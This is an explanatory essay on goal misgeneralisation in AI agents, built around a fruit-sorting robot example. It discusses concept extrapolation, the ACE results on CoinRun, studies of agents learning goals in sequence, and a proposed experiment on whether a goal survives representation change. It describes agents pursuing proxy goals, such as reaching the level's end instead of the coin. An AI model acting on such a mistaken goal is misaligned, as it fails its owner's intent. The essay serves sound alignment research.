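Sometimes the training data can't show which of two concepts a person meant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this with a spurious ratio, the share of examples on which a wrong rule and the right one give the same answer. If the fruit robot has 1,000 labelled photographs and 20 show green apples, the ratio for sorting by colour is 0.98. If no photographs show green apples, the ratio is 1, and more photographs of the same kind won't show which rule the person meant.

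Stuart Armstrong, who led the CoinRun retest, calls his approach to this problem concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong uses "model splintering" for any case in which the concepts behind a goal break down. Ontological crises are an extreme case, and deciding whether a repainted car is still a car is a trivial one. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal across the break. For the fruit robot, it could work like this:

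1. Find several readings of the goal that fit every labelled example, such as "sort by colour" and "sort by kind".
2. Search new, unlabelled observations for cases where the readings disagree, such as a green apple.
3. Ask the owner about one of those cases, or act on a cautious combination of the readings.

The unlabelled observations matter because the number of possible readings is huge. In Armstrong's example, each image shows either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the images by any of hundreds of small strokes. New images with a zero above a one show that the digits can vary separately.

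*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) tests a related method on images and text with a spurious ratio of 1, meaning that a spurious feature always matches the label in the training data. The method trains one network to make several predictions that all fit the labelled data but depend on each other as little as possible on new data. Someone then chooses which prediction to use.

Armstrong and colleagues applied concept extrapolation to CoinRun with a program called ACE. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places and received no reward there. ACE then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After training for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. A cautious version that maximised the average of both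 candidates got it in 65.42 percent, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent.

The improvement is encouraging, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the standard agent had no extra practice on levels with the coin in new places. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it found the two candidates.

Averaging suits CoinRun because an agent can often both get the coin and reach the end. It wouldn't help with the green apple, because one reading gives the left crate a score of 1 and the right crate 0, the other reverses these scores, and both crates average 0.5. Armstrong agrees that cautious combinations don't work for directly opposed values.

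Filan objects more generally that past data fit endless readings of any goal, and asks what would make a program ignore the odd ones. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps growing. Past data can't rule out that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance will want a low one once the record reaches a certain new length. Armstrong appeals to simplicity, to people's own views about how their preferences should behave, and to the idea that many odd readings cancel out. He compares the difficulty to the problem of induction, which people cope with in science. His answer seems reasonable for blockchains, which almost nobody's values depend on, but it doesn't explain how a robot should tell an irrelevant new variable from an important one.

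Armstrong describes asking a person as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks getting the right reading onto the list is harder. If the fruit robot asks whether to sort by colour or by kind, and its owner wants the ripe fruit first, neither answer will help. After the robot builds a "ripe" variable, it could repeat the search and offer the missing reading, but it would need a reason to reopen a question its owner had already answered.

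### Agents that go on learning

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learned one goal and then another. The agents moved through small mazes towards an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. In the main analysis, 12 agents trained on one object and 96 trained on two in turn, for three million steps each. The researchers then gave every agent 276 choices between two objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

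The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An object that scores one point more than its rival should win 73 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73 percent of the remaining choices.

After training on a second goal, agents were still attracted to features of the first, even if the second goal didn't include them. If the goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the new ones. The order of training could therefore change the final preferences. If the fruit robot behaved similarly and learned to fetch red apples and then green ones, it might come to value the shape of apples and learn little about green.

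Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line followed colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. An engineer can't safely assume that the same kind of feature will always have more influence.

Brown and Young also predicted choices from an agent's training history, with a simple model of a few variables. They did not examine how the representation inside the networks had changed. They also changed the goal between stages, whereas the fruit robot's owner wants the goal to stay the same while the robot's concepts change.

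*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports interventions at several checkpoints of an agent with a single goal. When researchers moved the agent's starting point near the goal, it headed for the closest region whose representation was similar to the goal's, even if there was a shorter path to the goal. Such an agent's route could change whenever its representation does, even if nobody changes the goal.

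*Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent* (2026) describes a simple agent whose representation settled, shifted when researchers disturbed its input, and settled again. The agent had no task, so the experiment couldn't show whether a goal would have survived the shift.

### Testing one goal before and after redescription

Most of these tests examine one network after training has stopped. They can show what its goal is tied to at that moment, but an owner also needs to know whether the same goal will still be tied to the same thing after the robot rebuilds its representation. Researchers could test this directly in a simulated kitchen:

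1. Train a robot to put apples on the left and limes on the right, with enough green apples to separate kind from colour. Store the goal inside the robot, for example as a reward predictor that reads its latents.
2. Test the robot on unusual scenes, such as green apples or limes in red light. Edit the latents that represent kind, and check that the robot switches crates.
3. Make copies and stop all outside reward for sorting. Let some copies keep learning about new objects and rebuild their representations. Give the others the same experience but freeze their encoders.
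4. Confirm that the representations in the first group really have changed, by comparing old probes with new ones and by testing for distinctions that the robot couldn't make before.
5. Repeat the tests from step 2 on both groups, without giving them any new labels. Make the edits in the original latents and in whichever latents now represent kind.

The simulator's own record of each fruit should determine the score. Suppose the copies that rebuilt their representations fall from 95 to 70 percent correct on the unusual scenes, while the frozen copies fall from 95 to 90. The extra loss of 20 percentage points would be the estimated effect of changing the encoder.

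A lower score could also mean that the robot had forgotten how to grip fruit. To check, the researchers could ask it to put any piece of fruit in a particular crate. If it can still do that but sends green apples to the wrong side, it has lost the goal rather than the skill. If it still sorts correctly but editing "kind" no longer changes its choice, the goal may have become tied to something else that happens to give the same answers in these scenes. The edit may also have failed, so the researchers would need to test more scenes to tell which explanation is right.

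They should repeat the experiment with the goal stored as a picture, as a sentence and as a reward predictor that an engineer repairs after each change. This would show which forms of the goal survive the changes and how much the repair helps. They would also need to know how small a change the tests can detect. They could find out with the method in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which starts with an exact representation of the distances to a goal and gradually adds noise while keeping the learning algorithm the same. Adding known amounts of damage to the fruit robot's stored goal would show how much damage it takes to make its sorting worse.

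Some test scenes should have no correct answer under the original request. For example, the researchers could introduce crab apples only after the robot has learned to sort. If copies of the robot that began with the same goal put crab apples in different crates, their training didn't settle whether crab apples count as apples, and the robot should ask its owner.
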